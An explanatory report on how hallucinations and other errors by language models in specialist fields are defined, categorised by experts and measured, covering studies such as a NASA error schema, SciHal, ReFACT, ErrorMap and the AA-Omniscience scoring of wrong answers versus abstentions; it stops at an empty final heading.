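# Hallucinated and Wrong Answers from Language Models in Specialist Fields, and How They Are Measured

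## What counts as a hallucination and what as an ordinary error

In the loosest sense, a hallucination is text from a language model that sounds right but is wrong or unsupported. Researchers also have several stricter, conflicting definitions, and a model's measured hallucination rate depends on which one they use.

An example comes from aeroacoustics, the study of noise made by moving air. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists questioned the model Mixtral-8x7B about their own papers. One of them asked about "BVI noise". BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, in which a helicopter's rotor blade hits the swirl of air left by an earlier blade and makes a slapping sound. The model expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem", a mathematical term whose initials are BVP.

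It then based its answer on that. The scientist had asked whether the "compact assumption", a shortcut that treats all the sound from a blade as reaching the listener at once, would distort the high-frequency part of BVI noise. The answer explained how the shortcut affects the monopole term, which is the sound a blade makes by pushing air aside, but BVI noise belongs to the dipole term, the sound of changing forces on the blade. The explanation was internally consistent, and a reader from outside the field would have had little reason to doubt it.

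Mixtral is a small model from December 2023, but far more popular systems make the same error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT's answer was "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude's was a closed-end investment fund and DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The intended answer was the Production Guild of Great Britain.

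Language models in late 2026 solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, but they still give confident wrong answers to plain factual questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, calls this mix of high scores on difficult tests and failures on some basic tasks "jagged".

### How a model comes to give an answer

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. At this stage the model is a very good autocomplete. Given "Adam Kalai was born on", it will supply a date, whether or not the date was in the training text.

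Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human or automatic raters prefer, partly to reduce falsehoods. One method used in post-training is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, such as clinical notes. An outside firm can also use fine-tuning to adapt a model to the firm's field.

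A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which can make a large difference on small tasks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

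With retrieval, a program first searches a collection of documents or the web for passages relevant to the question, then gives the model both the question and the passages. Mixtral had been given such passages when it misread BVI. A closed-book answer comes from the model's training alone. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for marking the answers.

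All of this is harder in specialist fields. Few people can check the answers; it took a researcher in rotor noise to catch the BVI mistake. Exact details decide whether an answer is right, so writing "monopole" instead of "dipole" makes a whole paragraph wrong. Less has also been written about these subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions on law, research, medical guidelines and coding, calls information "niche" when it rarely appears in the data, and a model has had few chances to learn such facts.

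### The rival definitions

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage in a summary that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. As language models became more capable, people also began using it for false statements about the world in general.

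Kalai and colleagues use this last sense, in which a hallucination is a plausible falsehood. In their 2025 paper, they divide all plausible responses to a question into valid responses and errors. "I don't know" is valid. Any response containing a falsehood is an error, so a long biography with one wrong date counts as an error, although the researchers acknowledge that degrees of hallucination would be more natural in that case. Hallucinations are only one kind of error. A misspelled greeting, for example, is an error but not a hallucination.

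Fan and colleagues call an output a hallucination if it lacks grounding, meaning that neither the knowledge stored in the model nor the documents it was given support it. They explicitly exclude retrieval of irrelevant documents, outdated or skewed training data, and faulty reasoning, such as 1 + 1 = 3.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality, meaning correctness about the world. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted the games that summer, but it agrees with what the model learned, so *HalluLens* counts it as a factual error and not a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a model is given a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and is asked where they took place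 according to the document, "Paris" is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

This definition is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues get around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. Fan and colleagues object that a model may have learned a fact somewhere else, so a conflict with Wikipedia proves little. They make the model cite its sources and check those. This is workable, but it measures whether a source can be found for a claim now, not whether the model had grounds for it. The definition based on falsehood is also difficult to apply, because it requires someone who knows the truth, and that person may be hard to find in a specialist field.

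Liu and colleagues try to unify the definitions. They argue that anyone who counts hallucinations has chosen a reference "world" that determines what is true, which part of that world is available to the model, and a policy for cases where sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In their example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while one who studies general question answering might call it correct. The scheme requires both to state what they checked the answer against, though it does not determine which of them is right.

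Researchers define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations in different ways. A 2023 survey by Ziwei Ji and colleagues set the standard usage, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source text, and an extrinsic one cannot be verified from it and may well be true. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucinations as those inconsistent with the training data. Kalai and colleagues also include those that contradict external reality. They classify a miscount of the Ds in a word as intrinsic, because the word appears in the question.

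The other pair is factuality, which is whether an answer is correct about the world, and faithfulness, which is whether it sticks to the text and instructions supplied. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), Huang and colleagues proposed this pair to replace the older one, while Augenstein and colleagues wanted to keep factuality out of the concept of hallucination.

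Some researchers would replace the word "hallucination". Many of them prefer "fabrication", which is most useful in a narrow sense, for a hallucination that names something nonexistent, such as a paper, a court case or a software package. Others favor "confabulation", the clinical term for false stories that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, keep "hallucination" for any confident wrong answer and give "confabulation" a narrower meaning. They reword a question that the model got wrong, without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the settings that control randomness. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two",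 though they know that the ark was Noah's. If the model answers no version correctly and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it answers no version correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they record uncertainty instead of a hallucination.

The distinction is useful because it separates knowledge that the model cannot reach from knowledge that it failed to apply. However, the formal rule labels the question rather than each answer, so a confidently wrong answer is not counted as a hallucination if the model answers "I don't know" to even one rewording of the question.

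Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that they had done so in their own work.

### Six hard cases

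The definitions agree on easy cases. For example, a made-up birthday stated without hedging is a hallucination under all of them. The table applies three of the definitions to harder cases in which the model expresses no doubt.

| Case | Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | Output without support (Fan and colleagues) | Confident wrong answer (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim with an invented citation | Yes: the citation is false | Yes: the reference fails | No: the answer is correct |
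| A correct lucky guess | No | Yes: nothing supports it | No |
| A superseded medical guideline, given as current | Yes | No: stale training data | Yes |
| An arithmetic slip | Yes | No: faulty reasoning | Yes |
| A true answer to a different question | No: nothing in it is false | No, if a source supports it | Yes: the question remains unanswered |
| An error copied faithfully from a source | Yes | No: the source supports it | Yes |

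No row has the same verdict in every column. Some verdicts come directly from the papers. Fan and colleagues explicitly address invented references, stale data and bad arithmetic, and Kalai and colleagues give letter-counting errors as an example of hallucination. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to a case that its paper does not discuss.

OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate*, compares a model to a student who does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question, guesses, and may happen to be right. A lucky guess counts as correct if answers are marked for truth, but should count as a hallucination if they are marked for support. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls a correct fact a "finetuning hallucination" if the model saw it in pretraining but not in fine-tuning. A citation check will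 usually miss a lucky guess, since a true statement tends to have a source somewhere.

The definitions differ on how to classify an answer that repeats a superseded guideline. A doctor who gets the dose from last decade's guideline has the wrong dose, and it hardly matters to the patient that the model reproduced its training data perfectly. It matters a good deal to the developer, because the remedy is to give the model a newer document, and training it to be more cautious might do nothing.

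A check that tests only whether statements are true can miss an answer to the wrong question. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, one scientist asked how to make diffractive optics, components that steer light by diffraction. The answer described their properties and uses, almost all of it accurately, but didn't explain how to make them.

When a source document contains a wrong figure, whether a summary that repeats it counts as a hallucination depends on what Liu and colleagues call the conflict policy. If the policy treats the document as the authority, the summary is faithful, and one that corrects the figure without saying so is a hallucination. If the policy treats real-world facts as the authority, repeating the figure is a hallucination and correcting it is not.

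The choice of definition affects the measured hallucination rate. If the six cases were six answers from one model, Kalai and colleagues' definition would count four as hallucinations, Fan and colleagues' would count two, and Kim and colleagues' would count four, only three of which are the same as Kalai's. The unit of counting matters as much. If each answer contained ten claims and the flaw affected only one of them, the rate of plausible falsehoods would be 67% by answer (four in six) but about 7% by claim (four in sixty). The rate of unsupported claims would be about 3% (two in sixty).

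Measured improvement depends just as much on the choice of definition. Replacing the old guideline in the model's training data with the current one would reduce Kalai's count from four to three and leave Fan's at two. Training the model to decline where it had guessed would halve Fan's count and leave Kalai's unchanged, but the model would also give one fewer correct answer.

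## The kinds of error that specialists find

Many of the errors that specialists find in a model's answers about their own work fall outside most definitions of hallucination. These include leaving out the main result, answering a different question and mixing up two papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues at the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center sorted complaints like these into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

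### How the scientists built the list

The team wrote a question-answering program around Mixtral-8x7B. For each question, the program retrieved up to 60 sentences from the papers and passed them to the model. The team instructed the model to answer only from those sentences, to cite the paper and section, and to say when the answer was not there. Two scientists on the team then questioned the program about papers they had written. One asked 28 questions about five papers on aeroacoustics, and the other asked 40 about four papers on non-destructive evaluation (testing a part for flaws without damaging it).

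The two scientists wrote feedback on all 68 answers and gave each problem a short label. The team gave them two broad ideas to start from: errors of inclusion, where the answer contains something false or irrelevant, and errors of omission, where it lacks something it needs. The team's language-model developer labelled the same answers. The scientists and the developer produced 49 different labels in total but had only 20 in common.

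One answer described how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The developer marked it as short on detail. The scientist, who knew the history, also saw that it left out the engineers' first test, which led to most of their later improvements. The whole team merged the labels into seven categories over three two-hour meetings.

Ten other scientists and engineers at Langley, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, then tried out the list. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. In a two-hour session, they first read the answers and commented freely, then judged them again with a checklist based on the categories. All seven categories turned up in the free comments. However, the team that made the list also sorted the comments and reused its existing labels wherever they fit, which weakens this as confirmation of the list.

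### The seven categories

Incorrect answers range from entirely wrong to wrong in one detail. In one answer, the model explained an author's method more or less accurately but wrote p_x where the paper has p_a(x, t), and p_y where it has p_s(y, r′). The written explanation would be acceptable, but anyone who tried to use the equations would make mistakes.

In this scheme, hallucinations are plausible falsehoods. When one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the model replied that it changes light through processes such as reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The answer left out diffraction, which is how the component works. In other answers, the model cited table 19 of a paper with four tables and page 13 of a ten-page article.

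An answer can be incomplete even when everything in it is correct. When asked how engineers had characterized a microphone, the model correctly listed four measurements: sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and noise floor. It left out the sound level and frequency used for calibration, the calibration equipment, and the conditions of the noise-floor test. The results depend on those specifications, so a reader with only the list could draw the wrong conclusions.

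Errors are harder to notice when the model misinterprets the question. A scientist asked for the results of an experiment with an actuator, a device that turns a signal into movement, and got an accurate account of its design goals. Another asked how a team had put real and simulated air-traffic data into a comparable form, and the model explained how the team had made the simulation more realistic.

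Synthesis errors occur when a question covers several papers. Given four papers, the model described a theme common to "all three" and then used material that appeared only in the fourth. More often, it discussed each paper separately without connecting them.

Formatting problems include an answer that referred to points A and B without defining them. Eight of the ten scientists also complained that answers were wordy, which makes other errors harder to find.

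The last category, system failures, covers the program's technical limits. For example, a scientist asked what type of microphone architecture a paper had developed, and the program replied that the text did not explicitly state it, even though the paper's whole purpose was to explain that architecture.

Across the 188 questions from both stages, incorrect and incomplete answers were the most common failures. They made up 59% of recorded errors on questions about research methods. Hallucinations' share of errors was highest, at 15%, on questions where the model had to criticize a study's assumptions or evidence. These percentages are shares of recorded errors, not of answers, and they would understate any kind of error that nobody looked for.

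The percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The team chose Mixtral, a small model, because it ran on local computers and let them see which sentences the program had retrieved. Many newer models can do things it could not, such as read figures. The categories should stay useful for longer, since even a much better model can omit a condition or answer a related question instead of the one asked. They may not suit every field, though, because all the scientists came from one NASA centre. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that historians might add anachronism, and medical researchers might add mistakes about the strength of evidence.

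### Why omissions need their own count

Martin-Boyle and colleagues judge correctness and completeness separately, which gives four kinds of answer.

| | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Accurate, and covers what the question needs | True as far as it goes, but lacks a detail that the reader needs |
| **Incorrect** | Covers every part of the question, but with factual errors | Leaves out essentials and makes false claims |

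The microphone answer belongs in the top right cell. A grader who checked each statement in it would find no errors, because this method doesn't detect the missing specifications. Researchers who study search measure precision, the share of an answer's content that is right, and recall, the share of the content it should contain that is there. If a full answer should contain the four measurements and the three sets of specifications, the model's answer has a precision of 100% and a recall of 57% (four in seven).

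A false statement needs to be checked against a source, while an omission needs a follow-up question or a better way of extracting details from the paper. Omissions are also harder for an outsider to detect. One of the scientists worried that readers would not know that an answer had ignored an important section unless they had read the paper closely themselves.

In *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) looked at 136 pieces of user feedback on a commercial product's AI-generated answers to research questions. The most common complaint, at 34.6%, was that the answer missed the main concept. Factual errors accounted for 21.3%, as did answers that were too general.

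Completeness is hard to grade because someone has to decide what a complete answer contains. Some scientists at Langley wanted full technical detail, while others found the same level of detail verbose and preferred a summary. A grader can look up whether a number is right, but has to know what the reader wants it for to judge whether the answer needed it.

### What the scientists overlooked

The ten scientists checked answers against their papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one of them set out to check the references, though others came across bad citations by accident. One noticed a mistake in their own name.

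In the study's results table, one scientist reported invented citation details, such as a false author, journal or page number, during the free comments, and eight did so during the checklist stage. The text names only five people at that stage. The eight and the five are both counts of scientists, not of faulty citations, and the paper does not explain the difference. The five may be examples, or one of the figures may be a mistake. Even on the lower figure, half the group found invented citation details once a checklist question prompted them to look.

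The increase on the second reading was largely confined to citations, so the scientists probably tended to overlook citation errors until the checklist asked about them. The checklist also asked about invented terms and invented numbers. One scientist had noticed each of these during the free comments, and no others reported them on the second reading. Extra time might still explain part of the increase, since no comparison group reread the answers without the checklist.

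Expertise helps little in catching wrong references. A specialist in rotor noise can see at once that an answer has called a dipole a monopole, but has to look up a page number like anyone else. Invented references also appear in published research. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched for them in papers from the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a main venue for research on language models. The number of papers with at least one rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025, or from about 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. Most of these papers had only a few, which are hard to spot by eye but can be found by matching titles against a database.

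The number of errors a specialist finds therefore depends on what the specialist was looking for. A long checklist only partly solves this. The printed version has 31 questions (the paper's limitations section gives 34), and the scientists found it tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest having software check citations, page numbers and notation, and keeping the experts for errors that take knowledge of the subject to find.

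### Categories built in other ways

A set of error categories can start from specialists' complaints or from the source text. In 2025, Li and colleagues at the publisher Elsevier ran SciHal, a competition to detect hallucinations automatically. They collected answers to 488 research questions from Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant, along with up to 20 abstracts that supported each answer. They extracted 4,592 claims from the answers, and specialists in five fields labelled each claim by comparing it with the abstracts.

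| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | An abstract backs the claim and none contradicts it | 38.7% |
| Related but unverifiable | The abstracts share the topic but do not cover the point | 20.3% |
| Negation | The claim states the opposite of an abstract | 15.4% |
| Misinterpretation | The claim overstates, understates or reasons badly | 10.8% |
| Entity error | A person, place, product or other name is wrong | 5.6% |
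| Unrelated and unverifiable | The abstracts are about something else | 4.1% |
| Numeric error | A number is wrong | 2.9% |
| Missing information | The claim drops something critical, such as a condition, and so misleads | 2.1% |

Li and colleagues had a language model plant errors in 65% of the claims before the specialists saw them, to get enough examples of each kind, so the shares are not error rates for Scopus AI. The label for missing information is also much narrower than an omission in the NASA study. It covers, for instance, a claim that exercise improves mental health when the finding in the abstract was only for regular exercise combined with a balanced diet. If an answer leaves out a finding altogether, there is no claim to label, so the scheme cannot record the complaint that users made most often.

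Wang, Preiß and colleagues planted all the errors in *ReFACT* (2025). They took highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit, and had a language model either reverse a statement (527 cases) or swap one term for another, such as "RNA" for "DNA" (474 cases). Human checkers kept only the altered answers that were coherent and false, fewer than 60% of the last batch. Because the researchers know which words changed, they could mark the exact location of the error in all 1,001 pairs of original and altered answers.

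The mark lets researchers test whether a model can locate an error as well as detect that there is one. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly judged whether a single answer was sound 67% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. It located 66% of the reversed statements but only 47% of the swapped terms. When shown the swapped term, it restored the original in 28% of cases. Llama-3.3-70B, also from 2024, had a much wider gap, locating 69% of the reversed statements but only 13% of the swapped terms. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model had to pick out a whole sentence for a reversal but the exact term for a swap. Both models are old, so the scores no longer show what the best systems can do. *HalluPeer* (2026), a newer benchmark built on peer reviews of scientific papers, also treats detecting, classifying and locating a hallucination as separate tasks.

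Researchers who plant errors can label them in almost any way they like. In *SciHallu*, Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025) labelled theirs by size (a word or phrase, a sentence, or a whole paragraph) instead of kind. They started from 66,552 paragraphs in papers from 2018 to 2021, before the use of language models became widespread, and assigned the sizes at random in equal numbers. Data of this kind is good for testing detectors, but it doesn't measure how often models make each error on their own.

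In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort real errors. They sampled about 7,000 wrong answers by 83 models on 35 sets of test questions covering medicine, mathematics, code and other subjects. The sorting model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each wrong answer with the reference answer and, where available, up to three correct answers from other models. It gave the first major error in each wrong answer a short label. It then grouped the labels into broader categories, revised these with each new batch, and ended with 17 categories.

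The largest category was a missing required element, with 15.6% of failures, followed by misunderstanding the task, with 11.5%. Factual errors made up only 5.7%. Omission and misreading therefore rank high in a list that no specialist wrote and that covers dozens of models besides Mixtral, which is some evidence that these categories apply more widely. The percentages do not apply to specialist questions, because many tests check whether a model follows instructions or fills in the fields of a software command.

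Even in medicine, what counts as an omission depends on the reference answer. One question asked what Tasmar, a drug for Parkinson's disease, contains. GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's use and risks. The reference also listed 13 inactive ingredients, including talc and two iron oxides, so the answer counted as an omission. A pharmacist checking for an allergy would agree that the answer was incomplete, but many patients would not.

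Some types of answers need their own error labels. Fan and colleagues use a separate set for code, and researchers who study derivations usually mark the first wrong step.

### Whether the labels hold up

The categories overlap, even within one scheme. In the NASA study, hallucination is both a pattern under incorrect answers and a separate category. The swapped equation symbols are listed as both an incorrect answer and a formatting problem. The answer about BVI noise has two labels, one for inventing an expansion of the acronym and one for misreading the paper. Martin-Boyle and colleagues apply every label that fits, so their counts can add up to more than the number of faulty answers.

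Ashury-Tahan and colleagues allow one label per failure, so the percentages add up to 100, but this leaves out any errors after the first major one. They concede that the categories are "inherently soft". Their example is an answer containing the claim that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Another molecule, tRNA, does that. The mistake could be classed as a factual error or as confusion about what the two molecules do.

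Specialists also often disagree with each other about labels. In SciHal, a second specialist labelled the claims on which the first had disagreed with a language model, about half of the total. The two specialists agreed on 55% of these claims with three broad labels (supported, contradicted or unverifiable) and on 44% with all eight labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.30 for the broad labels and 0.23 for the eight. Agreement over the whole set would probably be higher, since these were the difficult claims.

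Agreement between the specialists depended heavily on the kind of error. The first specialist marked 27 of the difficult claims as numeric errors, and the second gave 18 of those the same label. The first labelled 105 claims as having missing information and the second labelled 79, but they agreed on only four. The second considered 37 of the first specialist's 105 fully supported. Li and colleagues had a third specialist settle the disagreements after seeing both earlier labels and the reasons for them. This gave each claim a single label, but it does not show that three other specialists would have reached the same one.

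Wang and colleagues report higher agreement between pairs of annotators, 72.56% on a sample of 100 altered answers. But their annotators were judging whether an altered answer was good enough to keep, not sorting errors into kinds.

A language model can apply the same instructions thousands of times, but its labels are not stable either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the instructions and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand, and 25 named a different error. A second model accepted about 91% of the original analyses, but this is weaker support than it appears because agreeing with an explanation is easier than producing the right one.

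Part of the trouble is that some labels describe a symptom and others a cause. "Incomplete" describes the answer's text, while "retrieval failure" describes what happened inside the program. In one case, a scientist received an answer stating that a paper gave no specific numerical results, although a table on page 8 contained them. If the program never passed the table to the model, the error was a retrieval failure. If the model received the table but didn't use it, the error was an omission. The answer reads the same either way. The NASA team could inspect the retrieved passages, but it left system failures off the checklist because recognizing them requires knowledge of how language models work.

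ErrorMap tries to identify the causes of errors. It instructs the judging model to describe the weakness in the other model's thinking, such as failing to recognize a fact, and not just the resulting wrong choice. But the judge sees only the written answer, which does not always reveal how the model arrived at it. None of these labels record how much damage an error could do, which requires a separate severity scale.

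One wrong answer from the NASA study can be labelled under three of the schemes. The question was about EFIT, a method of simulating how ultrasound travels through a material. The model wrote that the simulated wave speeds differed from theory by less than 2% and from experiment by as much as 16%. The paper gave differences of 1% to 14%.

| Scheme | Label | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Incorrect answer: right concept, wrong details | If the model made up the figures, the answer contains a hallucination |
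| Li and colleagues | Contradiction: numeric error | If the figures are in the paper but not in its abstract, the claim is related but unverifiable |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Factual error | If the model calculated the percentages and slipped, it is a computation error |

The researchers assigned only the first label; the other two follow from the published definitions. The 16% is equally wrong in all three rows. A grader can determine the second row's label by reading the abstract. In the other two rows, the label depends on whether the model misread, invented or miscalculated the number, which the grader can't tell from the finished answer.

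## Scoring short factual questions when a model may decline to answer

Most of these disputes over labels don't arise when a question has one short correct answer, such as a name or a date. The grader only has to decide whether the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. Researchers still disagree about how to turn the counts of these three outcomes into a score, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models.

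Researchers and testing companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different scores. In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses it for wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. A model that answers 95 questions correctly and five wrongly has a hallucination rate of 5% by Kalai's definition and 100% by the company's.

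### Five measures of the same answers

Suppose a model is asked N questions. It gives c correct answers, p partly correct answers and i incorrect answers, and abstains on the other a questions, so N = c + p + i + a. The table compares three invented models on 100 questions each, with no partly correct answers.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | c, i, a | 60, 36, 4 | 50, 10, 40 | 95, 5, 0 |
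| Accuracy | c/N | 60% | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong answers per question asked | i/N | 36% | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers per question attempted | i/(c + p + i) | 37.5% | 16.7% | 5% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | i/(p + i + a) | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Net score | 100(c − i)/N | 24 | 40 | 90 |

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced this hallucination rate and the net score in *AA-Omniscience*, for a benchmark they built at Artificial Analysis. They originally called the net score the "Omniscience Index".

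Model C is the best of the three on every measure except the hallucination rate, where it is the worst. The rate leaves out the 95 questions that C got right. C answered the other five wrongly and declined none, so its rate is five out of five. The rate is useful for showing what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer, but it doesn't show how often a user will receive a wrong one. It also covers different questions for each model (40 for A, 50 for B and five for C).

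Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions a model did not answer correctly gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model did not answer the other 32.8% of questions correctly, and 72.6% of 32.8% is 23.8%, so it answered 23.8% of all questions wrongly, far fewer than the hallucination rate alone might suggest. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about 25.5% of its attempts were wrong.

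The website Live in the Future mixed up the denominators when it compared models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, and the site divided 86 by 57 to get 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one. However, the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model gave wrong answers to 37% of all questions. That is about 0.65 wrong answers for each correct one, less than half the published figure.

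### When a guess is worth making

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, but an examiner can choose any penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has a probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1 − q)L. The model should answer only if this is above 0, which means q > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Model A | Model B | Model C |
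|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 | 95 |
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 40 | 90 |
| 9 | 90% | −264 | −40 | 50 |

With no penalty, the score is accuracy, and even a wild guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives the net score. A penalty of 9 suits work in which one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right answers do good. At that penalty, a model that declined every question would score higher than both A and B.

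A attempted 36 more questions than B, and got 10 more right (about 28% of the extra answers) and 26 more wrong. A therefore scores higher than B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.38.

An examiner can also reward abstention. Kalai and colleagues point out that giving 0.75 points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer. Under either rule, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. They use the reward in their experiment because people find it easier to understand.

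Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave a little. They argue that this kind of grading encourages models to guess.

Ranking models by accuracy can put the less reliable one first. On SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its later model GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and declined only 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and declined 63.2%. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right gives o4-mini a net score of about −56 and GPT-5-mini about −5.

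### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, applies a penalty of 1 for wrong answers to specialist questions. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. Another asks which county contained a farm that was the subject of a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

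A program that uses GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. One draft question asked which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Since many cases have, the program added that the Privy Council had decided this one in 2020. It discarded a question about when the documentation for a version of Python was last changed, because that tested knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

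The developers tested each AA-Omniscience question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Error rates on this benchmark are therefore probably much higher than error rates on the questions professionals ordinarily ask.

Models answer closed-book. They are instructed to give only the answer and to be clear if they do not know it, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instructions do not include the size of the penalty, so a model that declines when its chance of being right is below 20% arguably follows them as well as one that declines below 50%. The second policy will usually earn a higher net score.

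Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues chose it because its grades agreed with human grades more closely than those of three other models they tested. For the question about coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it is not certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

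Some of the marking rules are strict. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a software package, the grader marks "1.5" incorrect. If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been one of two philosophers, the grader records no attempt, even if one of the names is right. A partly correct answer adds nothing to the net score, so it earns the same as declining.

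Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions and keeps the rest private so that developers cannot train models on the full set. It acknowledges that the benchmark is limited because all the questions are in English, many of the sources come from the United States and Britain, and GPT-5's wording may favour models from the same family.

### Results at launch

Only three of the 36 models in the paper had a net score above 0. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest, 4.8, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The table takes accuracy figures from the paper and hallucination rates from both the paper and the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The share of wrong answers and the approximate net scores follow from those two numbers.

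| Model, November 2025 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 would have tied in a ranking by accuracy, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 10 more questions per hundred. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch and still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it had learned so few of the facts. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such a model may suit work with search, where it can look up the facts it lacks.

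The best model also depended on the domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in both health and the domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Smaller models also did better in some domains than others. Grok 4 Fast, for example, was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. An engineering firm that chose by the overall ranking could have passed over a better model for its field. A firm would need its own questions to compare models reliably within one domain, because the 600 public questions are too few.

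Larger models generally had higher accuracy, but not lower hallucination rates. Among models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B guessed less than versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2, a larger model, and so had a higher net score.

### Results since then

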